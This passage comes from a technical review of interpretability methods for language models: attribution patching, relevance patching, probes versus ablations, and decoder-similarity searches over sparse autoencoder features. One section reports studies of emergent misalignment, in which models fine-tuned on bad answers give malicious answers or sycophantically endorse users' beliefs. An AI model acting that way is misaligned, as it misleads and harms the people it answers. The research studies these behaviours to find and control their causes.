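With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in the sigmoid example rises from 0.015 to 0.42. More points would bring it closer to 0.50.

Averaging the slope can also correct the estimate when one feature backs up another. Suppose two features have activities 1 and 0.9, and the measure equals the larger activity. Removing the stronger feature lowers the measure by only 0.1, because the other feature keeps it at 0.9. But the slope at the current activity is 1, so plain attribution predicts a drop of 1. If the stronger feature's activity falls to zero in small steps while the other stays fixed, the slope is 1 for the first tenth of the way and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.1, which gives the correct drop.

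That calculation needs a separate path for each feature. Zhang and Wang estimate that separate paths for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Moving all the features together along one path takes much less compute, but then the stronger feature in the example remains stronger than the other at every step, and its estimate goes back to 1.

Attention can also cause false negatives. An attention head uses the softmax function to convert its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score hardly change the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. *AtP* (2024) recalculates the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after it. It also describes a second kind of false negative, in which a component's large positive and negative effects nearly cancel.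 To address this, it drops random parts of the backward pass so that the effects do not always cancel.

Because attention weights add up to 1, gradients can also make two influential tokens look unimportant. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering the score of one shifts its weight to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged. The gradient is then zero for both tokens, although the head needs at least one of them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this "attention self-repair". Its method, GIM, changes the softmax's temperature in the backward pass so that these gradients don't vanish, and makes two other changes to how gradients pass through the model.

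### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the model's forward pass unchanged but replaces some of the slopes in the backward pass, following an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, Llama's MLP blocks use SiLU, which multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x). SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so estimating the input's effect as input times slope gives zero, even though setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP treats sigmoid(x) as a constant, here 0.22, and uses it as the slope. The estimate is then −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the input's exact contribution.

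The method treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant in the same way. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. For a product uv, input times gradient gives uv for each factor, which adds up to twice the output. Halving the gradient corrects the total.

RelP also holds the attention weights fixed. This avoids the problems with softmax slopes but leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where later heads attend. So a feature that helps a head find the right word to copy could receive too little credit.

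*RelP* (2025) reports estimates that match measured effects more closely than plain attribution does on the name task. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten, and the features it selected usually preserved the behaviour better. The features were only slightly better for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, though, and no better for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Researchers using residual-stream SAEs, the kind in most of the experiments described so far, therefore have less reason to switch to RelP.

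In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) take a newer approach and learn the scores by training. They start with equal scores for all components. At each training step they choose a random number k, keep roughly the k components with the highest scores, and blend the others towards their values on a counterpart prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. They prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, so further training can be seen as improving on that method.

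The method has the highest score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests how well the top-ranked components preserve a behaviour. Training took 5,000 steps in the experiments on neurons and SAE features. Because training rewards sets of components that preserve the answer, a component's high score is evidence about sufficiency and doesn't estimate the effect of removing that component alone.

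### Finding and correcting bad estimates

Zhang and Wang correct attribution by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let s be the edit, a′ − a, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. The main part of the error is then

error ≈ ½ sᵀHs

One more backward pass computes this correction term for one component. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that detects repeated names had a measured effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest. Attribution estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still far below the measured effect, and moved the head up to 12th.

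The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate, and for this head it was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, another small model, Zhang and Wang flagged every head and neuron with a score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that inaccurate. The score takes little compute and helps in choosing which components to ablate, but it can't establish whether any one estimate is accurate.

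Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the edit, so the component's own activation function doesn't reliably predict which estimates are bad. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

The correction can overshoot when the edit is large. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22.3% to 47.5% of the range of effects. Splitting the edit into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18.0%. In GPT-2 small, the same procedure reduced the error from 18.1% to 3.0%, slightly below the 3.3% error of integrated gradients with ten steps.

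In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use real interventions to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They therefore measure a sample of components exactly, some with small estimates and some with large ones, and add the median error to every unchecked estimate. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same compute to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

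Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of attention heads exactly on some prompts of a factual task, then used those measurements to correct the heads' estimated average effects on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% without further interventions. These gains may matter less for single SAE features, whose estimates are often already accurate.

A list of the top attributions may also miss features that matter. To check for them, *AtP* recommends setting aside the components with high estimates and patching random subsets of the rest. If the patching changes little, any missed effects are probably small.

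### Features behind misaligned completions

Dupré la Tour and Mossing used attribution to look for the causes of an undesirable behaviour in whole answers. Their work builds on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as wrong health advice or insecure code. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, a behaviour researchers call emergent misalignment.

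Wang and colleagues ranked the 2.1 million features of an SAE by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every token, and had a language model grade the answers. The ten features that most strongly produced misalignment ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so testing only the top 100 would have missed six of them.

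To get a better shortlist, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and found prompts that it answered in a misaligned way only some of the time. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For each completion, they averaged each feature's attribution over the prompt's tokens. They then subtracted the aligned completion's average from the misaligned one's in each pair and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

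Later text cannot change the activations on the prompt, so these are the same for both completions in a pair and only the gradients differ. The result therefore estimates how much the feature raised the log-probability of the misaligned completion relative to the aligned one. If a feature raises both log-probabilities equally, for example by promoting fluent English, its effects should cancel out.

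Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. They tested both lists by steering the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the results. The attribution list contained more features that changed misalignment in the expected direction, and its average change was larger.

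They repeated the experiment with 148 pairs of completions on a model that sometimes endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it should not. The attribution list again did better in both directions of steering.

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both experiments. It also steered the model towards the bad behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on long, emotional political arguments, and its decoder direction promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

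These experiments are good evidence that attribution finds features that can control a behaviour, but steering differs from ablation because it pushes the activation along a direction whether or not the feature was active. In the earlier example, the feature with g·d = −2 and average activation could pass a steering test even though ablating it would change nothing. Steering the misaligned model away from a feature is closer to removing it, but a fixed-size push can go well past the point where the feature is absent.

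Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not compare attribution with the gradient alone, which by their own reasoning should be best at finding features for steering. That comparison would show whether accounting for each feature's activity improved the list. To test whether the provocative feature produced the 35 misaligned completions, one could ablate it on the same prompts and compare the drop in the completions' log-probability with the drop from ablating similar random features.

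### Agreement among methods is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes trust a ranking of features more when several attribution methods produce similar rankings. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether this is justified for SAE features. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when the feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

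Xie and Al-Moubayed ran GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews and recorded the SAE features at layer 7 on the last token. They trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. They then applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to the probes. To measure real effects, they ablated or steered the features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

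For the neural-network probe, the importance rankings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 across 116 features. They correlated much less with the size of the steering effects at the last token: 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for integrated gradients and 0.197 for gradient times input. No method reliably predicted whether a feature would make the output more positive or more negative. In repeated steering tests on random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 associations between attributions and effects remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

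Agreement between the three methods proves little, most clearly in the case of a linear probe. The probe's slope is constant, so all three methods reduce to the same formula and agree perfectly even if the probe has nothing to do with how the model works.

The study's attributions explained the probes' outputs, but the measured effects came from GPT-2's own logits, so the study does not show that gradients through the language model itself are equally unreliable. A probe can use a feature that predicts sentiment but has no influence on which word GPT-2 writes next. The estimates were far more accurate in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, where the gradient ran through the model to the output being studied. Before trusting an attribution, a researcher should therefore check that it explains the same output that the intervention will measure.

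Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. In 100 pairs they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP could distinguish randomly chosen features from those whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

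Deleting a word may spread small changes over many features. The features that responded to the word may also be inactive in the edited sentence, which leaves little activity to attribute. It is therefore safer to measure a word's contribution by computing attribution on the sentence that still contains it.

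## Ranking features by how their activity tracks the behaviour

Attribution needs a behaviour measure with a gradient, but many behaviours come only with a label, such as "refused" or "answered correctly". A simpler method that works with either is to run the model on many prompts, record every feature's activity, and rank the features by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour. This requires no interventions or backward passes. It is a good way to find candidates, but while it can show that a feature's activity predicts the behaviour, it can't show what would happen if someone removed or amplified the feature.

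### Four common scores

Correlation is the simplest score. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, compute it between a feature's activity z and a score y for the model's answer, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

r = cov(z, y) / √[var(z) var(y)]

The correlation is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if y rises in a perfect straight line with z. The researcher can calculate it from running totals, without storing the activity of hundreds of thousands of features on every prompt.

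The difference in mean activity compares prompts that show the behaviour with prompts that do not. Strongly active features tend to have larger differences, so researchers often divide by the spread of the activity, which gives a statistic called Cohen's d:

d = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature's activity averages 3 on refusals and 1 on other answers, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, then d = 1.

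A rank test such as the Mann-Whitney U test sorts all the prompts by the feature's activity and checks whether those with the behaviour tend to rank higher. A few extreme values have little influence on the result.

A linear probe fits a straight line that predicts the behaviour measure from the activity. With a single feature, the slope of that line is the probe coefficient:

β = cov(z, y) / var(z)

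The slope β is the correlation in different units, and it does not establish what an intervention would do. If β = 0.5, lowering the feature's activity by 2 would not necessarily lower the behaviour measure by 1.

### What the scores are good for

Cho and colleagues use correlation only to make a shortlist. In each layer, they take the feature whose activity on the generated tokens correlates most positively with success at a task. They then steer the model with each one and keep only those that improve its performance. For Llama 3.1 8B, they started with one feature from each of 31 layers and kept 24 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 5 for a harder version of the same test.

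Choosing features by correlation worked better than choosing them at random or by shuffled scores, so the shortlist was informative. But the number of features that passed varied so much between tasks that a high correlation alone is weak evidence that a feature will pass.

The exact order of a ranking is also a poor guide to steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested scores based on mean activity, frequency of activity and mutual information, a measure of association that also detects curved relationships. Steering success rose quickly as they added more of the top-ranked features, then levelled off or fell. When they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, some of the mixtures steered the model better than the original top 100. Higher-scoring features were still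 more useful on average, so it makes sense to test a long list from the top down, but not to treat rank as a measure of a feature's effect.

### Features that only track the behaviour

A feature can rank highly because it responds to something that usually accompanies the behaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between text with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "but", so they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

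For each remaining candidate, a language model wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature met the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning itself. These tests concern what activates a feature, and a feature that responds to "wait" could still influence how the model continues. In a small study, however, steering with these features barely changed the model's performance.

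In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions and used the Mann-Whitney test to find two kinds of features. Compared with confident right answers, "incorrectness" features were more active on confident wrong answers, and "uncertainty" features were more active on uncertain right answers. They then suppressed the features they had selected.

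If incorrectness features caused mistakes, suppressing them should have improved accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppression had almost no effect on accuracy for 68% of the 137 incorrectness features tested, and the average change was −0.03 points. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points. The same statistical test had therefore selected both features with a large effect on accuracy and features with almost none.

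The incorrectness features were also much more weakly associated with their label, with values of d below 0.8, while some uncertainty features exceeded 6. The category was unstable too, since only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their classification when Patel and colleagues used a looser definition of confidence. So the strength of an association may provide some information about a feature's effect that statistical significance does not.

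*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing a probe direction from each of three models. Each direction predicted when its model would abandon its answer. Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although even the weaker one predicted capitulation significantly better than chance. Removing the strongest, which scored 0.778, reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score above which removal has an effect.

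A feature's position in the network is one explanation for why its activity may not predict its effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. For each feature, they multiply the decoder direction by the model's final weight matrix to get the 20 tokens the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much more likely a token from the list becomes when they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, which takes one run of the model.

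In the Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but moderate steering with it had no clear effect on the text. Stronger steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Ranking features by activity would place this one high for any behaviour that accompanies the word.

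Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with an earlier benchmark's scores for SAEs. In their own experiments on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the score by about 86% at one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 21% at another (from 0.387 to 0.470). The filter is useful, but some of the reported improvement must come from other differences in how they steered.

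### Why recordings do not determine the effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic based only on recorded activations and outputs can solve this problem.

A small example shows why. Suppose that activation vectors have two entries and that the researcher has recorded two prompts. The vectors are (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the behaviour measure F is 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. At least three functions fit these recordings:

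F(x) = x₁

F(x) = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 1)

F(x) = x₁ − 5(x₂ − 1)

All three functions give the same values on both prompts, because x₂ is 1 each time. If an intervention adds 1 to x₂, the behaviour measure stays the same under the first function, rises by 5 under the second, and falls by 5 under the third. Correlations, mean differences, rank tests and probe coefficients depend only on the recordings, so they are the same in all three cases, and we cannot use them to tell even whether the effect is positive or negative.

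The general argument has the same structure. Let H be the activation vector and F(H) the behaviour measure. Let V contain every direction that can be built by combining differences between the recorded activation vectors. In the example, V contains only the direction of x₁. Now take any vector ζ perpendicular to V and any recorded activation vector h₀, and define another function:

F_ζ(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₀)

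The added term is zero on every recorded prompt, so F and F_ζ fit the data equally well. If ū is the average edit that an intervention makes and α is its attribution under F, then its attribution under F_ζ is

α + ū·ζ

If ū lies even partly outside V, we can make this sum equal any number by choosing ζ. The measured effect of the intervention shifts by the same amount. Assuming that the model responds smoothly doesn't help, because adding a linear term leaves the curvature of F unchanged.

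Edits easily fall outside V when there are few prompts, since N prompts provide at most N − 1 independent directions. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven comparable prompts, while the activation vectors had 768 to 4,096 entries per token. Typically, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V. This is partly because the groups were small, and a larger collection of prompts would cover more directions.

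More data may not be enough to make a probe work for interventions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes fitted to a toy transformer's activations by ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. The probes recover the target variable but fail when used for interventions, even with exhaustive data.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can get the missing information directly. The three functions in the example have different gradients, so one backward pass would distinguish them.

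### Three reasons a probe's prediction can differ from the attribution

Suppose a probe reads a feature's decoder direction at the last token. Its prediction for an intervention, ρ, is the average change in what it reads multiplied by its coefficient β. The attribution α is the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between them is always the sum of three terms:

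ρ − α = s + c − e

Here s is the Stein residual, c is the omitted-variable term, and e is the edit-gradient covariance.

**Stein residual.** A probe measures the slope between prompts and a gradient measures the slope at each prompt, so the two can differ if the model's response is curved. Suppose F = x³, and x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The line through these two points has a slope of 1, so the probe predicts that adding 1 to x will raise F by 1. The gradient is 3x², which is 3 at both points, so the attribution is 3. Here the Stein residual is the whole difference, 1 − 3 = −2. It is zero if F is a straight line or the activations follow a normal distribution.

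**Omitted-variable term.** Features that are active together can get credit for each other's effects. Let the activation vector be H = (X, X), with two entries that are always equal, and let F = x₂, so that only the second entry affects the output. A probe that reads the first entry has the coefficient

β = cov(x₁, F) / var(x₁) = var(X) / var(X) = 1

It therefore predicts that adding 1 to the first entry will raise F by 1. But the intervention changes (X, X) to (X + 1, X), which leaves F at X. The attribution and the real effect are both 0. In the recorded data, x₂ rose whenever x₁ did, but the intervention raises only x₁. The omitted-variable term is 1, which accounts for the whole error.

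The same problem arises when a concept is split across several SAE features or when a feature is active at several tokens. If a feature is never active at the last token, a probe that reads only that token predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing, even if the feature has a large effect from an earlier token.

**Edit-gradient covariance.** Zero ablation makes a large edit where a feature is strongly active and no edit where it is inactive. If the model is also more sensitive to the feature where it is active, multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives the wrong attribution. Let x be 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and let F = x²/4. F is then 0 or 1, so the probe's coefficient is 0.5. Ablation changes x by −1 on average, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5 in F. The gradient is x/2, so the edit multiplied by the gradient is 0 on the first half of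 the prompts and −2 on the second, and the attribution is the average, −1.

In this last example, the probe happens to be right. Setting x to zero leaves F unchanged on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, so the real average effect is −0.5. Attribution overestimates the effect because the slope decreases as x falls. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but only an intervention can show which is more accurate. For steering, the third term is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

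### How large the difference is in practice

Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions with real interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, naming the right person, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They measured behaviour as the log-probability of the right answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task.

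They compared each prompt only with others that had the same task, answer and length. If they had pooled all the prompts for a task, differences between answers and lengths would have accounted for 63–82% of a typical probe coefficient. For example, a feature for Japan might correlate with success at naming capitals only because Tokyo is easy for the model to recall.

Guo and colleagues chose features using FDFI, a statistical score of how much each feature helps to predict the output, accounting for correlations between features. For steering with these features, the median ratio of the attribution to the probe coefficient was only 2.8–4.6%, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large, with medians of 58–92% and 41–59% of the coefficient, respectively. Random error in the coefficients could not explain the difference, because it never produced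 a median ratio as low as the observed one in 20,000 simulations for each model.

Attribution predicts the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and these steps showed that the probes were wrong. In each task, the ten largest probe coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times too large. The steps usually changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, so they confirm the slope but don't show what a larger edit would do.

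Ablations are a harder test for the probes, which predicted the sign of a single feature's effect less than half the time because they often predicted exactly zero, which counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution, but the probe predicted almost no change from ablating them, nearly always because they were never active at the last token.

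Reading more tokens only partly solves this. When Guo and colleagues averaged the activity over the whole prompt, the probes ignored at most 2% of the ablations. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, and the attribution was typically 6–30% as large as the prediction.

### Choosing features for an intervention

A score can misestimate the size of every effect and still rank the features correctly. Guo and colleagues tested the rankings on 28 combinations of model and task, checking whether each score put the feature with the strongest response to steering first. For a steering step of one standard deviation, attribution did so in all 28 cases, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2, compared with about 3 expected by chance. However, attribution and the steering response came from the same prompts, which favours attribution.

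For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by each method, ablated them together on prompts that the attribution ranking had not used, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. The table gives the size of this change in standard deviations.

| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
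| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Attribution produced larger effects than correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. The probe coefficient did badly partly because it gave high ranks to features that were rarely active on the new prompts. Attribution still did better than all three in every model when each effect was divided by the size of the edit.

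The comparison favours attribution in one respect. Guo and colleagues chose the set of features with the largest total attribution, so its members mostly push the answer in the same direction. The other methods ignored the direction of the association, so their sets could mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it, and the effects would partly cancel. Restricting the correlation ranking to positive correlations would show how much of attribution's advantage comes from this difference.

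The results for the other two scores are less clear. On Gemma 2 2B, the features chosen by FDFI had a larger effect than those chosen by attribution, and the mean difference did about as well. Across all four models, attribution beat FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage was not statistically reliable when Guo and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks. The study covers only one layer per model, and this comparison includes only three tasks for Llama.

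OpenAI's researchers also found that features with large attribution differences steered misalignment better than features with large activity differences. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) that projecting a probe's weights onto SAE decoder directions cannot replace measuring effects either.

On one prompt, attribution predicted the effects of ablating features better than FDFI's ranking did. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Attribution closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose the task by a rule that required attribution to do better, so the example is only an illustration.

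On a similar prompt about Italy, attribution again accurately predicted the effect of ablating each of the same two features alone. But when Guo and colleagues ablated ten features together, "Italian" became less likely, although the summed attributions predicted it would become more likely. This happened both with the ten features chosen by FDFI and with the ten chosen by attribution.

Attribution predicts the effects of large steering edits poorly, and its ranking of features is also less reliable for them. It ranked the most responsive feature first in 16 of the 28 combinations at a feature's highest natural activity, but in only 5 at five times that level. A researcher who plans to steer that strongly should therefore test the candidates at the intended strength instead of relying on either ranking.

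## Finding related features from decoder weights

The rankings described so far require running the model on prompts. A researcher who already has one relevant feature can look for others using the SAE's weights alone, by finding features with nearly the same decoder direction. The search can also start from another direction in the same space, such as a probe trained to predict the behaviour. Ablation experiments show that close matches are much more likely than random features to affect the behaviour, but that the search can miss most of the features that do.

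### The procedure

Let q be the starting direction and d_j the decoder direction of feature j. The researcher computes the cosine similarity for every feature in the dictionary:

cos(q, d_j) = q·d_j / (‖q‖ ‖d_j‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The decoder-weight neighbourhood is either a fixed number of features with the highest values or all features with values above a threshold. Computing these values for one feature takes about 38 million multiplications when there are 16,384 features and activation vectors have 2,304 entries, far fewer than a model with 2 billion parameters needs to process a single token.

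The squared cosine is the share of a decoder direction's squared length that lies along q. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about half, and 0.4 to only 16%. Even 0.4 is well above chance, since two random directions with 2,304 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

Some features are close to many unrelated directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small by subtracting the average activation on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it. A single SAE feature was the nearest match for eight of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Before concluding much from a neighbour, it is therefore worth checking whether it is also close to directions unrelated to the behaviour.

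### What similarity shows and what it leaves out

Two features with similar decoder directions add similar vectors to the activation when they are active. Suppose features a and b have decoder directions of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Then

d_b = 0.9 d_a + 0.436 e

where e is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to d_a. If g is the gradient of the behaviour measure, the slopes for the two features are related in the same way:

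g·d_b = 0.9 (g·d_a) + 0.436 (g·e)

A high cosine makes similar effects likely but doesn't guarantee them. If the behaviour depends only on d_a, feature b has 90% of a's effect per unit of activity. But if g·d_a is 1 and g·e is −3, the slope for b is 0.9 − 1.31 = −0.41, so b reduces the behaviour that a increases.

The cosine also doesn't depend on whether either feature is active on the prompt. The encoder determines that, and its weights can differ from the decoder's. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions. In Gemma 2 9B the average cosine was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was much lower throughout. Two features can therefore add nearly the same vector in response to different kinds of text.

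The cosine also doesn't depend on how later layers use the vector. Liu and Deng studied this use separately, by multiplying decoder directions by the weights that act on them. Multiplying by the model's final weight matrix gives the tokens that a feature promotes. Multiplying by the next layer's attention weights shows which heads the feature could influence, either by changing which tokens a given token attends to or by making that token more likely to be attended to.

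They checked these predictions by ablating features on the prompts that activated them most. For features that promoted a coherent group of tokens, ablation changed the logit of the most promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For control features that were active at the same token and had decoder directions of similar length, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. Ablating features flagged for their influence on attention also changed attention more than ablating their controls did in at least 88% of pairs.

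*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a similar success with cosines. It compares decoder directions with the vectors for individual tokens and selects features that are unusually close to one token's vector. In a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, all 2,872 selected features were active on their token at least once in 4,096 sequences. Ablation lowered the token's logit for 88.3% of them. Decoder weights can thus predict a specific effect when they are compared with the weights or tokens that the effect depends on, but a comparison between two decoder directions includes neither.

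### Duplicates and split features

Decoder similarity is well suited to finding duplicates and split features, because the question in both cases is whether several features add the same vector. Liu and Deng give a simple example of splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature that contributes the vector x. A larger dictionary may replace it with two features that contribute

αx and (1 − α)x

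for some α between 0 and 1. The two decoder directions have a cosine of 1, but any later component that responds linearly to x receives only a fraction α of the original signal from one feature and 1 − α from the other. With α = 0.5, ablating either feature shows half the effect, and a researcher who ranks features by their individual effects may overlook both. Ablating them together recovers the full effect.

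It therefore makes sense to look for near-duplicates of each feature that ablation or attribution has identified, and to ablate them together with that feature. If the split features respond to different contexts, the test needs prompts from all of those contexts, or some of the features will be inactive.

A search with a high similarity threshold won't find every feature that carries the same information. In the first-letter task, the decoder direction of the "short" feature has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, so a search for near-duplicates would probably miss it. The results also apply only to one trained SAE, since another training run can produce different features.

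### Following a feature from layer to layer

The search can also match features between SAEs trained at different places in the same model. A vector that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a feature in one layer's residual stream often closely matches one in the previous layer's.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses decoder weights to trace where a feature comes from. The method takes the feature's decoder direction f, scaled to length 1, and finds the closest feature in each of three other dictionaries: those for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. The closest feature is the k whose decoder direction d_k maximises the cosine f·d_k. The best matches' cosines, one from each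 dictionary, suggest the feature's origin.

| Match in the previous residual stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature was already there and passed through unchanged. |
| High | High | The feature was already there and this layer modified it. |
| Low | High | This layer created the feature. |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity does not explain the feature. |

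What counts as a high similarity varies between layers. Features change too much for direct comparisons between distant layers to work well, so Laptev and colleagues trace a feature over a longer distance by matching features in neighbouring layers and chaining the matches.

All the dictionaries must describe vectors in the same space. The public SAEs for attention in Gemma 2 2B use vectors with 2,048 entries, but the residual stream has 2,304, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention SAEs.

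They tested the matches at three layers of Gemma 2 2B by ablating a feature's predecessor and checking whether the feature became inactive. Ablating the closest match succeeded much more often than ablating a random one of the five closest, so the ranking of the matches is informative about cause and effect. When a feature had active matches in several places, ablating only one of them reduced its activity less, as expected if several sources contribute to it.

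The test supports using the closest match as a first guess. But it left out features with no active matches, so it can't show how many causes the search misses.

Laptev and colleagues also used the chains for steering. To keep the model from writing about physics and other scientific subjects, they started with ten relevant features and added their matches in other layers. Suppressing this larger set worked better than suppressing the original ten, judged by both the absence of the topic and the coherence of the text. Some of the improvement may come from spreading the edit over more layers. Using the method to promote a topic made the topic more prominent but often made the text less coherent.

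### Strong effects between dissimilar features

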